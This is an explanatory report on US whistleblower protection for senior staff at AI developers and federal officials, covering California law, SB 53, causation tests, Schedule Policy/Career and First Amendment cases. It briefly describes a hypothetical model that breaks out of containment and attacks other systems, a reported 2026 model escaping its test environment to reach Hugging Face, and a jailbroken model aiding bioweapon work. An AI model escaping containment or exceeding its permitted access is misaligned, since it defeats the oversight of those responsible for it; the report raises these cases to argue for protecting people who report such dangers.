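# Whistleblower Protection for Senior Staff of AI Developers

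## What does a whistleblower law do, and who counts as senior staff?

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside their own organisation, and a whistleblower law forbids the employer from punishing them for it. In the United States, protection comes from a mix of federal and state statutes, court-made rules and company policies rather than a single law. Some of these exclude people near the top of an organisation. That exclusion could matter a good deal at companies that build advanced AI, because senior people decide whether a model is safe enough to use.

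A hypothetical vice president for safety works at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Her team's tests show that a new model, when left to work alone, breaks out of the computer systems meant to contain it and attacks other systems. The company has not released the model, but its engineers use it every day. She objects to the chief executive without result, then writes to the state attorney general, the state's chief law officer. Three weeks later the chief executive dismisses her, saying he has lost confidence in her judgement.

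Without a whistleblower law, an employee fired for reporting wrongdoing would probably have no claim. Employment in nearly every American state is "at will" by default, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none. A statute or a contract can prohibit firing for particular reasons. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues that the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies some interference with the freedom of employers and workers to set their own terms.

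Courts have made their own exception for dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, count 44 states that recognise it, but add that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation. The Institute for Law & AI is a little more hopeful because reports that increase public safety often qualify, but it concedes that even an employee with a lawyer will find it hard to predict what a court would do. Because of this uncertainty, someone deciding whether to report a concern needs the protection of a statute.

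### The parts of a whistleblower law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the natural statute to apply to her case is that state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code.

The law's personal scope, meaning who it protects, covers employees. The vice president is an employee, so she falls within it. A contractor who tested the same model would not, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

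Section 1102.5 covers information about a violation of federal, state or local law. This requirement poses a problem for her case, discussed below, that is unrelated to her rank.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. Wilson and colleagues sort recipients into three levels: someone within the organisation, a government body, and the public, usually through the press. Section 1102.5 covers reports to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. An attorney general clearly qualifies. California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to the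 local news story *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Internal options narrow with seniority, from several layers of management for a junior engineer to the chief executive and perhaps the board for a vice president.

Under section 1102.5, a whistleblower needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, so she is still protected if she makes an honest mistake on reasonable grounds. Other statutes require only good faith, a looser standard that depends more on her honesty than on the quality of her evidence. A head of safety who has test results should meet either standard.

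A report that meets these conditions on subject, recipient and belief is a protected disclosure, and it is unlawful to punish the person who made it. The ban usually covers other punishments as well as dismissal. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects staff of publicly traded companies who report fraud, also forbids the employer to demote, suspend, threaten or harass them.

She must then show causation, meaning a link between the report and the dismissal. The last part of the law is the remedy. She can typically sue or complain to an agency, and if she succeeds, she may get money or her old job back. Statutes may also fine the employer, but California's fine is capped at $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI reasonably thinks will not deter a developer with revenue above $500 million. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from the employee's own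 lawsuit.

### Dangers that break no law

The vice president's company may not have broken any law. Legislatures mostly prohibit conduct whose harms they already understand, and a new model's abilities may surprise even the people who trained it. The danger also exists before anyone has been harmed, so there may be no victim or offence. The Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical tester who finds that a model, with a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company deploys the model anyway, and the tester tells the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect the tester unless the deployment violated a law or regulation.

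Something close to what the vice president feared has already happened. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it would have been unclear whether an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body was protected.

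Employees have tried to get around the gap by looking for a law that a company's dangerous conduct might break indirectly. When OpenAI staff complained to the federal securities regulator in 2024, they argued in part, according to Wilson and colleagues, that a company misleads its investors if it fails to keep its public safety commitments. Staff at a company that had made no such commitments could not use this argument. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object on similar grounds to protecting only reports of a breach of company policy, because developers would then have a reason to keep their policies weak.

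The better-tested solution is to protect reports of danger as such. Bullock and Arnold list several statutes that already do this. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who reasonably believe they have evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois has a similar rule for employees generally, and a federal railroad statute covers good-faith reports of a hazardous safety or security condition. Applying such protection to AI developers nationwide would be new. A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would count a developer's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger as a violation in itself, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

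Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that nothing about developing dangerous AI was then illegal. That is no longer quite true in California. SB 53, signed that September, made some failures of safety reporting unlawful and protected certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The definition of those risks, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), includes risks from a developer's own "use" of a model. But the law's main duties concern transparency, and a developer could meet all of them while running a model that its head of safety thinks is dangerous.

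The gap affects AI staff of every rank. If a statute protects only reports of lawbreaking, extending it to chief scientists and vice presidents still won't protect them when they report something legal. Trade-secret law has the same condition. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the vice president attached her team's test results to the letter, and those results counted as trade secrets, she might lack that immunity as well.

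Protecting whistleblowers also does not guarantee that anyone will act on their reports. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

### Proving that the report caused the dismissal

Suppose a statute does cover her letter, but the chief executive says he dismissed her because he had lost confidence in her. Many whistleblower statutes, including section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley, deal with such disputes in two steps.

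First, the employee must show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the employer's action, which means that it played some part, though it need not have been the main reason. She must show this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not.

If she succeeds, the burden of proof moves to the employer, which can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This same-decision defence requires "clear and convincing evidence", which is well above the more-likely-than-not standard.

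In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, Justice Kruger (2022), writing for the California Supreme Court, showed how much the choice of legal test matters. Wallen Lawson looked after a paint company's products in a chain of hardware stores. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for, so that the stores would have to sell it at a discount and the company could avoid buying it back. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. He had also been missing his sales targets, and some months later the company dismissed him on the recommendation of several people, including the same supervisor. A federal trial court rejected his claim under an older test, from the 1973 case *McDonnell Douglas*, which ultimately requires the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. Lawson could not prove that, but the contributing-factor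 test did not require him to, because it recognizes that an employer can have both a good reason and an unlawful one.

At least under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee does not have to prove malice either. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and he lost his job soon afterwards. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that he did not have to show "retaliatory intent", by which it meant something like animus. Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* explains that it would not have mattered if UBS had thought Murray would be happier in a job where he did not have to certify his reports as independent. Kruger had written that a Californian claim does require retaliatory intent, but the two rulings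 may be closer than they sound, since the U.S. Supreme Court rejected only a requirement of animus.

American courts disagree about how large a part the report must have played in the dismissal. The trial judge in Murray's case told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision, and the jury found for him; the award was $903,300. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the majority threw out that judgment, over one dissent, because a report must actually help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower, where the report affects the process but doesn't help cause the dismissal. In the *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025), Murray's lawyers counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the broader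 wording, though this is only one side's count. The Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

Suppose the vice president had overspent her budget twice, and the chief executive had also complained to a colleague about her "going outside". That remark, together with the gap of only three weeks between her letter and her dismissal, would probably satisfy the first step under either wording. The company would then have to persuade the court that it would have dismissed a vice president with the same record of overspending who had never written to the attorney general. A plan to replace her that dated from before the letter would help the company a great deal. A bare statement that the chief executive had lost confidence in her should not help much, because if he lost confidence over the letter, that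 reason is not independent of it.

### The ranks inside a developer

"Senior staff" here means employees with authority over a developer's strategy, models or safety decisions, such as a chief scientist, a vice president or a head of safety. Job titles are a poor guide to who has this authority. A senior researcher counts if she decides whether a model is ready for use, but not if she makes decisions only about her own experiments, however eminent or well paid she is.

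The usual American pattern looks like this, though company charters and individual contracts vary.

| Position | Authority | Contract | Who can remove the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | Leads technical work; may or may not decide how the company uses a model | Employment, usually at will | A manager or an executive |
| Manager | Directs a team and its budget | Employment, usually at will | A more senior manager or an executive |
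| Officer, such as the chief executive or general counsel | Runs the company's affairs and can act in its name | Usually employment, often with negotiated terms on severance pay and shares | The board; often the chief executive, for lower officers |
| Outside director | Votes on the board, which appoints and supervises the officers | No employment contract; usually a fee or shares | The shareholders, or whoever else holds the right to appoint |

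A vice president can fall into either of the middle rows of the table. Some are officers whom the board appoints, and others are managers with a senior-sounding title. The vice president in the invented example is an employee whom the chief executive can dismiss, and she has no seat on the board.

Officers count as senior staff. Directors need separate treatment, because most whistleblower law is employment law and an outside director is not an employee of the company. The company cannot fire her as it would an employee, but those who can reappoint her may decline to do so. Some whistleblower laws cover board members, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Labor Code and SB 53 do not.

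### How a law can treat rank

Legislators and courts have five main ways of giving rank a role, and a single legal system may use several of them:

- A seniority exclusion removes people from protection because of the rank or policy role of their post, as federal law does with some government officials.
- Courts can discount the person's speech, so that a senior employee keeps some protection but her role counts against her when they weigh it against the employer's interests.
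- Under a job-duties rule, a report that was part of the person's ordinary work gets less protection or none, which is awkward for a vice president whose ordinary work is to report dangers.
- A statute can protect only certain functions, as SB 53 does when it reserves protection for reports of catastrophic risk to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
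- Where a law pays rewards for information, it can limit them for officers, directors or compliance staff while still forbidding the employer to retaliate.

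## Which senior officials does federal whistleblower law leave out?

The clearest seniority exclusion in American law is in the statute that protects federal employees, section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The statute does not govern private AI developers, but it is worth studying because Congress has kept a seniority exclusion in it for almost fifty years, and because in 2026 the government began applying that exclusion to thousands more people.

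Section 2302 lists fourteen "prohibited personnel practices" that managers may not commit against employees or job applicants, including retaliation for whistleblowing. A manager may not dismiss, demote, transfer or threaten someone for disclosing what they reasonably believed was evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or waste, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An order to undergo psychiatric testing also counts as a "personnel action" that managers may not take in retaliation. Unlike California's section 1102.5, section 2302 protects disclosures about such dangers even when no law has been broken.

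Senior officials can fall outside section 2302 because, with few exceptions, it forbids retaliation only against people who hold, or have applied for, a "covered position".

### Covered positions

Section 2302 draws the posts it covers from three groups. The first is the competitive service, the default group, whose applicants usually go through open competition. The second is the Senior Executive Service, which sits above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations*, guidance from the government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes the Service's members as responsible for executive, managerial, supervisory or policy work. Section 2302 covers only the Service's career appointees. The third group is the excepted service, which consists of posts that the government has exempted from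 the competitive hiring rules. Section 2302 covers most of these too.

Congress then excluded two kinds of post from coverage. The first is any post the government has excepted from competitive hiring because of its "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Federal law treats people in these posts as policymaking employees. The standard example is a Schedule C appointee, who holds a political job with confidential or policy responsibilities and normally leaves when the administration changes.

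The word "because" makes the exclusion depend on why the government excepted a post. Some government lawyers hold posts in Schedule A, another part of the excepted service, and their advice may shape policy every day. They keep their protection as long as the government excepted their posts for a reason the exclusion doesn't list.

Under the other exclusion, the President may remove a post from the section's coverage if he determines that this is "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration". The text sets no minimum rank, so in principle he could exclude a junior clerk's post.

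The table shows how federal whistleblower law applies to the main kinds of senior post. The last row is Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career staff whose posts the government considers policy-influencing.

| Post | Covered position? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Career manager in the competitive service | Yes | Congress included the whole competitive service |
| Career senior executive | Yes | Congress included career appointees |
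| Noncareer senior executive | No | Congress included only career appointees |
| Lawyer in Schedule A | Usually | The government excepted the post for a reason other than its policy role |
| Schedule C appointee | No | The post is confidential or policymaking |
| Career manager in Schedule Policy/Career | No, according to OPM | OPM treats the post as policymaking; lawsuits dispute this |

An official's protection depends more on the legal category of her post than on how much power she holds. A career senior executive keeps her protection, while a GS-15 manager one level below her may have none. OPM told agencies not to move senior executives into the new schedule, reasoning that the 1978 Act had set up their service separately. Section 2302 also leaves out whole agencies, including the FBI and the CIA, whatever the employee's rank.

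An official loses protection because of her position's category only if the position was already in that category "prior to the personnel action". Congress added those words in 1994. Without them, an agency could have dismissed a whistleblower, then reclassified her job and argued that she had never had a claim.

A post can be excluded from protection after an employee makes a disclosure, as long as the exclusion comes before the employer acts against her. Suppose an agency learns in May that an employee has gone to its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. The President reclassifies her post as excluded in June, and the agency dismisses her in July. On a literal reading, the law no longer protects her for a disclosure it covered when she made it.

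She might argue that the reclassification was itself retaliation. "Personnel action" includes any significant change in working conditions, and her post was still a covered position when it was reclassified. She would probably struggle, because section 2302 forbids retaliation by an "employee" with authority over personnel matters, and the President may not count as one.

### Why Congress excluded policymaking posts

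Presidents had some freedom to remove policymaking staff before 1978. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the final rule on the new schedule, traces the history. In *Leonard v. Douglas* (1963), a federal appeals court allowed an agency to remove a man from a policymaking post because his superiors did not think him suitable to advance their policies. The 1978 Act gave career employees more uniform rights to appeal against dismissal but withheld those rights from excepted-service staff in policymaking posts. Congress kept that exclusion when it extended appeal rights to more of the excepted service in 1990.

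The usual justification for leaving these officials out is that voters elect a President to carry out a programme, and he can't do that through advisers he doesn't trust. This is a good reason to let him replace a speechwriter or a confidential assistant without a hearing.

Congress used the same phrase to exclude policymaking posts from two sets of protections. In chapter 75 of title 5, which governs dismissals for misconduct and similar reasons, the exclusion means that the agency does not have to justify a dismissal to an outside tribunal. In section 2302, it means that the agency can dismiss someone for whistleblowing without violating that section. The need for trusted advisers supports the first exclusion much better than the second. A President can replace a speechwriter he has lost confidence in without having the power to punish her for reporting embezzlement. The best counterargument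 is that dismissals for lost confidence and dismissals for whistleblowing are hard to tell apart once a lawsuit begins, and companies can make the same argument.

Whether Congress meant the phrase to cover career staff at all is now in dispute. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which challenges the new schedule, calls the phrase a term of art for political appointees, whose positions "are designed to follow the elected officials who appoint them". OPM took the same view in a Biden administration rule, *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024). OPM now says that it had never taken that view before the 2024 rule, and that the words have their plain English meaning.

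The text of section 2302 gives some support to the government's view that the exclusion for policymaking posts covers career staff as well as political appointees. Where Congress wanted to separate the two in that section, it did so openly, by covering only "career appointee" posts in the Senior Executive Service. It drew no such line in the exclusion. But a great many career employees advise on policy or handle confidential matters. If the exclusion applies to every post that fits its plain meaning, a President could move much of the upper civil service out of section 2302, and it is hard to believe that Congress intended this in an Act meant to protect whistleblowers.

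### Policy disagreements and reports that are part of the job

Even officials in covered positions are protected only for certain kinds of disclosure. Section 2302's definition of "disclosure" excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority". An official who tells Congress that her agency should have spent its money on railways instead of roads is not protected, because the agency was entitled to choose.

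An official regains protection if she reasonably believes that her communication is evidence of lawbreaking, a specific danger to the public or one of the other kinds of wrongdoing that section 2302 lists. A protected disclosure must concern one of those subjects anyway, so the provision removes less protection than it first appears to. Its main effect is probably to confirm that disagreeing with a policy is not whistleblowing. Her belief is reasonable only if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that she knew, or could easily have found out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

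This matters more to senior officials than to junior ones because more of their work involves policy choices. Suppose the head of a government testing team objects to her agency's choice of an AI model because she thinks a rival model is safer in general. She is probably making a policy argument. But if she has test results showing that the chosen model recommends dangerous drug doses to government hospitals, she is reporting a specific danger, even though choosing the model was a policy decision.

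Section 2302 also has a narrow rule for reports that are part of an employee's job. It covers only reports made in the normal course of work by an employee whose "principal job function" is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing", such as an internal investigator. Her report can still be protected, but she must show that a manager acted against her "in reprisal for the disclosure".

Most federal whistleblowers need to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the action against them. The special rule's wording suggests that an investigator must come closer to proving that the manager meant to punish her, but it does not specify how much more evidence she needs. Treating her differently is sensible because she may file critical reports every week, so almost any action against her will come soon after one of them, and the timing proves very little.

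Many safety staff would fall outside this rule. The head of a testing team could say that her main function is to measure how systems behave, and that she occasionally comes across wrongdoing. The ordinary test would then apply to her even if writing the report was part of her job.

Under Section 2302, a senior official also does not lose protection merely for reporting to her own supervisor, even if the supervisor took part in the wrongdoing. The same is true if she spoke instead of writing, if someone else had already revealed the information, or if she had a personal motive.

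### Schedule Policy/Career

President Trump first tried to apply the policymaking exclusion to career staff in October 2020, through an executive order that created a category called Schedule F. President Biden repealed the order in 2021. According to FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*, a government watchdog found that no agency had officially placed a post in Schedule F by then. Trump revived the plan on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. OPM issued its final rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March.

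People in the new schedule are supposed to remain career staff. Agencies generally hire them on merit, may not demand personal loyalty to the President, and do not expect them to leave when he does. But they are employed at will. An agency no longer has to give them a chance to improve, advance notice of dismissal or an opportunity to respond, and they cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal that hears disputes about federal dismissals.

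One of the two main reasons OPM gave is that agencies find it too hard to dismiss people who perform badly or commit misconduct. Its best figures come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which removed only five, four and seven tenured career employees for poor performance in fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2024, out of about 90,000. These figures probably understate how many poor performers lose their jobs, because they leave out anyone who resigned after a warning, but they are still very low. Surveys also show that only about a quarter of federal supervisors think they could remove a seriously underperforming employee.

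OPM's other reason is democratic control. It argues that an elected President must be able to rely on the people who carry out his policies, and that some career staff obstruct his instructions. It has less evidence for this. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, wrote that there were "many clear examples" of staff resisting or slowing a President's policies, but FedScoop reported that he implied without evidence that some officials pursue policies of their own.

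OPM received 40,500 public comments and classed about 94 percent as opposed, 5 percent as supportive and 1 percent as neutral or mixed. These percentages are better evidence of how strongly opponents felt than of how many Americans agreed with them, because people chose whether to comment and some wrote on behalf of large groups. One commenter claimed to represent 3,200 submissions.

OPM estimated that about 50,000 employees would move into the schedule. The most important change for whistleblowers is that they lose access to the Office of Special Counsel, which Congress created to investigate retaliation and other prohibited personnel practices and to seek remedies for employees. For staff in the new schedule, the employing agency now enforces those prohibitions itself.

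Neither of OPM's reasons explains this last change. If the problem is that supervisors cannot dismiss poor performers, the government could remove the dismissal procedures and still let the Special Counsel deal with retaliation. The Special Counsel lost that role for these posts largely because of the law's wording. The phrase that exempts a post from the dismissal procedures also takes it out of section 2302, so reclassifying a post to remove the procedures also removes the section's protection.

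OPM also seems to rely on the President's separate power to exclude posts for "good administration". Its *Policy Template*, a model policy that agencies can adapt, cites both of the exclusions in section 2302. The good-administration exclusion looks like the weaker basis, because it requires the President to exclude a post from the coverage of section 2302 itself. In *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the White House order of 3 June 2026 that carried out the transfers, Trump determined that good administration required him to except the posts from the competitive service, but he did not mention section 2302. If the courts decide that the posts are not policymaking ones, the government may find it hard to fall back on the good-administration exclusion.

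### The June 2026 order and the lawsuits

The order moved far fewer people than OPM had predicted. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026), published two days later, put the number at about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions (several people can hold the same position). Kupor said 97 percent of the positions were at GS-15 or above. The order also covered some people at GS-13 and GS-14, mostly at the Office of Management and Budget.

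Bednar, a law professor who had already warned that the schedule could politicise the civil service, reviewed the order's 229-page appendix. It listed 137 positions at the Office of Management and Budget, which had a workforce of 518, and 81 at the Department of Agriculture, which had more than 74,000 staff. Many of the job titles were managerial, and many concerned internal matters such as purchasing, budgets and human resources. The positions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, included epidemiologists and physicians. Bednar could not tell from the appendix what policymaking, if any, they did, although a job title alone does not settle that.

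Bednar suspects that the government started with senior and supervisory posts because they are the easiest to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins. That guess about motive fits the original estimate of 50,000 and OPM's instruction that agencies review their posts at least once a year. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tightens Grip on Federal Workers Even in Scaled-Back Form* quotes a simpler justification from James Sherk, a White House adviser on labour policy, that it was "almost impossible to fire a federal employee", even for serious misconduct.

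Several unions and advocacy groups have sued over the schedule, including the American Federation of Government Employees, the National Treasury Employees Union, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and the Government Accountability Project. They argue that the policymaking phrase does not cover career staff, and they also raise constitutional and procedural objections. Tenured employees have a property interest in their jobs, so taking away their tenure without notice and a hearing may violate their constitutional right to due process. Bednar thinks OPM ignored or misrepresented many of the comments opposing the rule, which could make the rule unlawful under administrative law.

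Most of the litigation was on hold until the President moved someone. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* describes an April 2025 filing in which the government argued that the union's injury was too speculative because the policy might never affect the people suing. The government can hardly make that argument about the 8,000 employees it has since moved, but it may still make it about employees who don't yet know whether they will be moved.

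No court appears to have decided whether the schedule is lawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* as ongoing in July 2026. Bednar hoped that lower courts would block the schedule but expected the Supreme Court to be much less receptive to a challenge.

Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported that a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled against the administration in October 2026 in a related dispute over "Article II" firings, named after the part of the Constitution that sets out the President's powers. Furman rejected the argument that the Civil Service Reform Act usurps those powers. His reasoning may help the plaintiffs in a general way, but it does not decide their cases, because the government relies on an exclusion that Congress wrote into the Act to justify Schedule Policy/Career.

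If the courts hold that the policymaking phrase covers only political appointees, reclassified staff should recover both their appeal rights and section 2302's protection for whistleblowers. If the courts rule instead that the government owed these staff notice and a hearing, the government might only have to repeat the transfer with better procedures.

### One complaint before and after reclassification

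OPM maintains that reclassified staff still have whistleblower protection, and its guidance says that an agency cannot dismiss them for just any reason. A presidential order requires every agency to adopt internal rules against the practices that section 2302 prohibits, and OPM's template for those rules copies the section's list almost word for word.

A GS-15 manager in the competitive service runs a team that tests AI systems before her agency uses them. She finds that a system for sorting reports of faulty medical devices puts some of the most urgent ones at the bottom of the queue. Her superiors decide to use it anyway. She tells the inspector general, and a month later the agency dismisses her for "poor judgement".

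Before reclassification, the agency would have had to warn her and let her respond before it dismissed her. She could then have taken her claim outside the agency, to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Zuckerman Law's *OSC's Role in Protecting Whistleblowers* (2014) lists three routes to the Board. She could have appealed the dismissal directly and raised retaliation as a defence. She could have complained to the Special Counsel and, if it did not resolve the matter, brought her own case. Or the Special Counsel could have brought the case itself. She would normally have had to choose between appealing directly and going to the Special Counsel.

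She would have to prove to the Board that her disclosure was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The timing would help her if the official who dismissed her knew about the disclosure. The agency would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she lost, she could ask a federal appeals court to review the Board's decision.

*Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, calls the process slow and costly and notes that some whistleblowers wait years for the Board's final decision. But at each stage, someone outside her agency would have examined the agency's reasons.

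If the June order had moved her post into Schedule Policy/Career before the dismissal, the agency could have dismissed her without warning. She could still report the faulty system to the Special Counsel, but she could not ask it to help her get her job back. If her agency had adopted OPM's template, she would have 15 business days to complain to the agency's general counsel, its chief lawyer.

The general counsel decides whether and how to investigate, and chooses an "unbiased agency official" from the same office to rule on the complaint. The office must issue a written decision within 60 days. The decision becomes final 15 days later, and the complainant cannot appeal. The general counsel or the head of the agency may reopen it, but only on their own initiative.

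OPM can fairly say that this is faster, and an employee who would otherwise wait years for a ruling might welcome an answer in two months if she trusted the person giving it. The template also bans retaliation against anyone who files a complaint, and FedScoop reported that OPM had promised to review agencies' actions for compliance.

An excluded official loses access to a decision-maker who does not work for the agency she is accusing. National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) points out that the agency's general counsel may be a presidential appointee and reports to the agency head. President Carter, who signed the 1978 Act, had promised federal employees "independent and impartial protection", and Congress wanted the Special Counsel and the Board to be free of presidential control. POGO thinks that without independent enforcement the remaining protection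 will be "merely symbolic".

Some agencies may investigate complaints honestly, especially complaints about a middle manager whom nobody at the top wants to defend. A GS-15 manager who accuses her superiors of ignoring a danger is in a worse position, because the person who rules on her dismissal works for the agency's leadership. The more senior the official, the more likely her complaint is to concern the people who control the process.

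Another weakness, which the critics mention less, is that the template omits the contributing-factor test and the agency's heavy burden of proof. It prohibits retaliation in the same words as section 2302(b), but those two standards come from a different part of the federal whistleblower laws. The official who hears a complaint could therefore require the dismissed employee to prove that her disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, or accept "poor judgement" as the reason on thin evidence, and still follow the template. Agencies may write stricter rules for themselves, but OPM does not require them to.

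She probably can't take the same complaint to an ordinary court. In *United States v. Fausto* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees excluded from the 1978 Act's appeal system cannot challenge their dismissals in federal district court. She might still have a constitutional claim that the government punished her for her speech, which courts decide under separate rules. If she belongs to a union bargaining unit, she may be able to use the union grievance procedure, but OPM has told agencies to seek rulings on whether policymaking staff can stay in those units.

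Some early evidence suggests that the change discourages people from speaking up. International Business Times UK's *'Now I Can't Say Anything'*, drawing on interviews by Federal News Network, quotes a reclassified employee at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who used to question research methods without fear. "Now I can't say anything," the employee said. "What if I get fired?" Kupor replied to such concerns that there were "zero loyalty tests" and that staff had only to carry out lawful instructions. A handful of anonymous interviews can't show how common this fear is. The fear also concerns ordinary professional argument, most of which section 2302 never protected. The difficulty of dismissing anyone used to protect that kind of argument, and the employee has lost that protection as well.

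POGO wants Congress to let reclassified whistleblowers sue in federal court and ask for a jury, partly because it thinks the Special Counsel and the Board have lost some of their independence, so returning the 8,000 employees to the old system would not be enough.

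## When may a government dismiss a policymaking employee for speech?

A federal manager who has lost her protection under section 2302 may still have a First Amendment claim if the government punished her for speaking. State and local officials can make the same claim. But the Constitution protects policymaking employees less than other public employees, and the federal appeals courts disagree about how much less.

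The First Amendment restrains only governments, so it does not protect staff whom a private AI developer dismisses. The cases about government employees are still a useful model, because judges have spent decades deciding how much loyalty an employer may demand from senior staff.

Two lines of Supreme Court cases are relevant, one about what an employee says and the other about which party or faction she supports. The Court has never explained how they relate when the employee is a policymaker.

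### The test for what an employee says

Marvin Pickering, an Illinois schoolteacher, wrote to a local newspaper criticising how his school board raised and spent money, and the board dismissed him. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. It weighed his interest in commenting on public matters as a citizen against the board's interest, as an employer, in running an efficient service.

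In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), by contrast, the Court ruled for the employer. Sheila Myers, an assistant district attorney in New Orleans, was unhappy about a transfer and gave her colleagues a questionnaire about how the office was run. The Court treated most of it as a private grievance. A judge will weigh an employee's speech only if it is on a matter of public concern, which the judge decides from its "content, form, and context".

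*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) added the condition that employees must be speaking as citizens, not as part of their official duties, for the First Amendment to protect their statements from the employer's discipline. Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo telling his supervisors that an affidavit used to get a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations, and he said they retaliated against him. The Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the memo because he wrote it as part of his job.

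The federal appeals court in Chicago set out the combined test in August 2026, in an opinion available as FindLaw's *James March v. Town of Grand Chute*. The employee has to get through these steps:

1. She spoke as a citizen. A statement she made as part of her job fails here, however accurate or important it was.
2. She spoke on a matter of public concern.
3. Her interest in speaking outweighs the government's interest in an efficient workplace.
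4. The government did something to her that would be likely to deter people from speaking, and her speech was a motivating factor.

The government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Unlike an employer under Sarbanes-Oxley, it doesn't have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

The job-duties rule in *Garcetti* is hardest on people who are employed to find problems. If the head of a government testing team reports a dangerous result to her superiors, she is doing her job, so her claim fails at the first step. The rule doesn't mention rank, but it probably affects senior people more, because they are responsible for more of what an organisation does. *Former interim police chief is ‘Garcettized’; loses free-speech appeal* (Hudson, 2023) describes the case of Patrick Fehlman, who had run a small Wisconsin police department for most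 of a year before returning to his post as an officer. He complained to the new chief about how the department was managed, and the appeals court held that his complaints were unprotected employee speech.

Speaking outside the organisation can be safer. In *Lane v. Franks* (2014), the Supreme Court protected the director of a community college's youth programme who had testified under subpoena about another employee's fraud. Under *Garcetti* and *Lane* together, an official may have more constitutional protection if she talks to an investigator than if she first warns her own boss, even though most employers would presumably prefer the warning.

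### The test for political loyalty

In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a new Democratic sheriff in Chicago had dismissed staff who lacked his party's backing. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment generally forbids such dismissals. It confirmed and refined the rule in *Branti v. Finkel* (1980) and later extended it to hiring, promotions and transfers.

The Court made an exception for policymaking and confidential employees. Elected officials rely on other people to carry out their programme, and a senior official who opposes it could quietly obstruct it. Under *Branti*, the test is whether party affiliation is "an appropriate requirement for the effective performance" of the job. In a party-affiliation case, a judge therefore asks whether politics was the reason for the dismissal, and then whether the post is one for which politics may be considered. If it is, the government wins without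 any balancing of interests.

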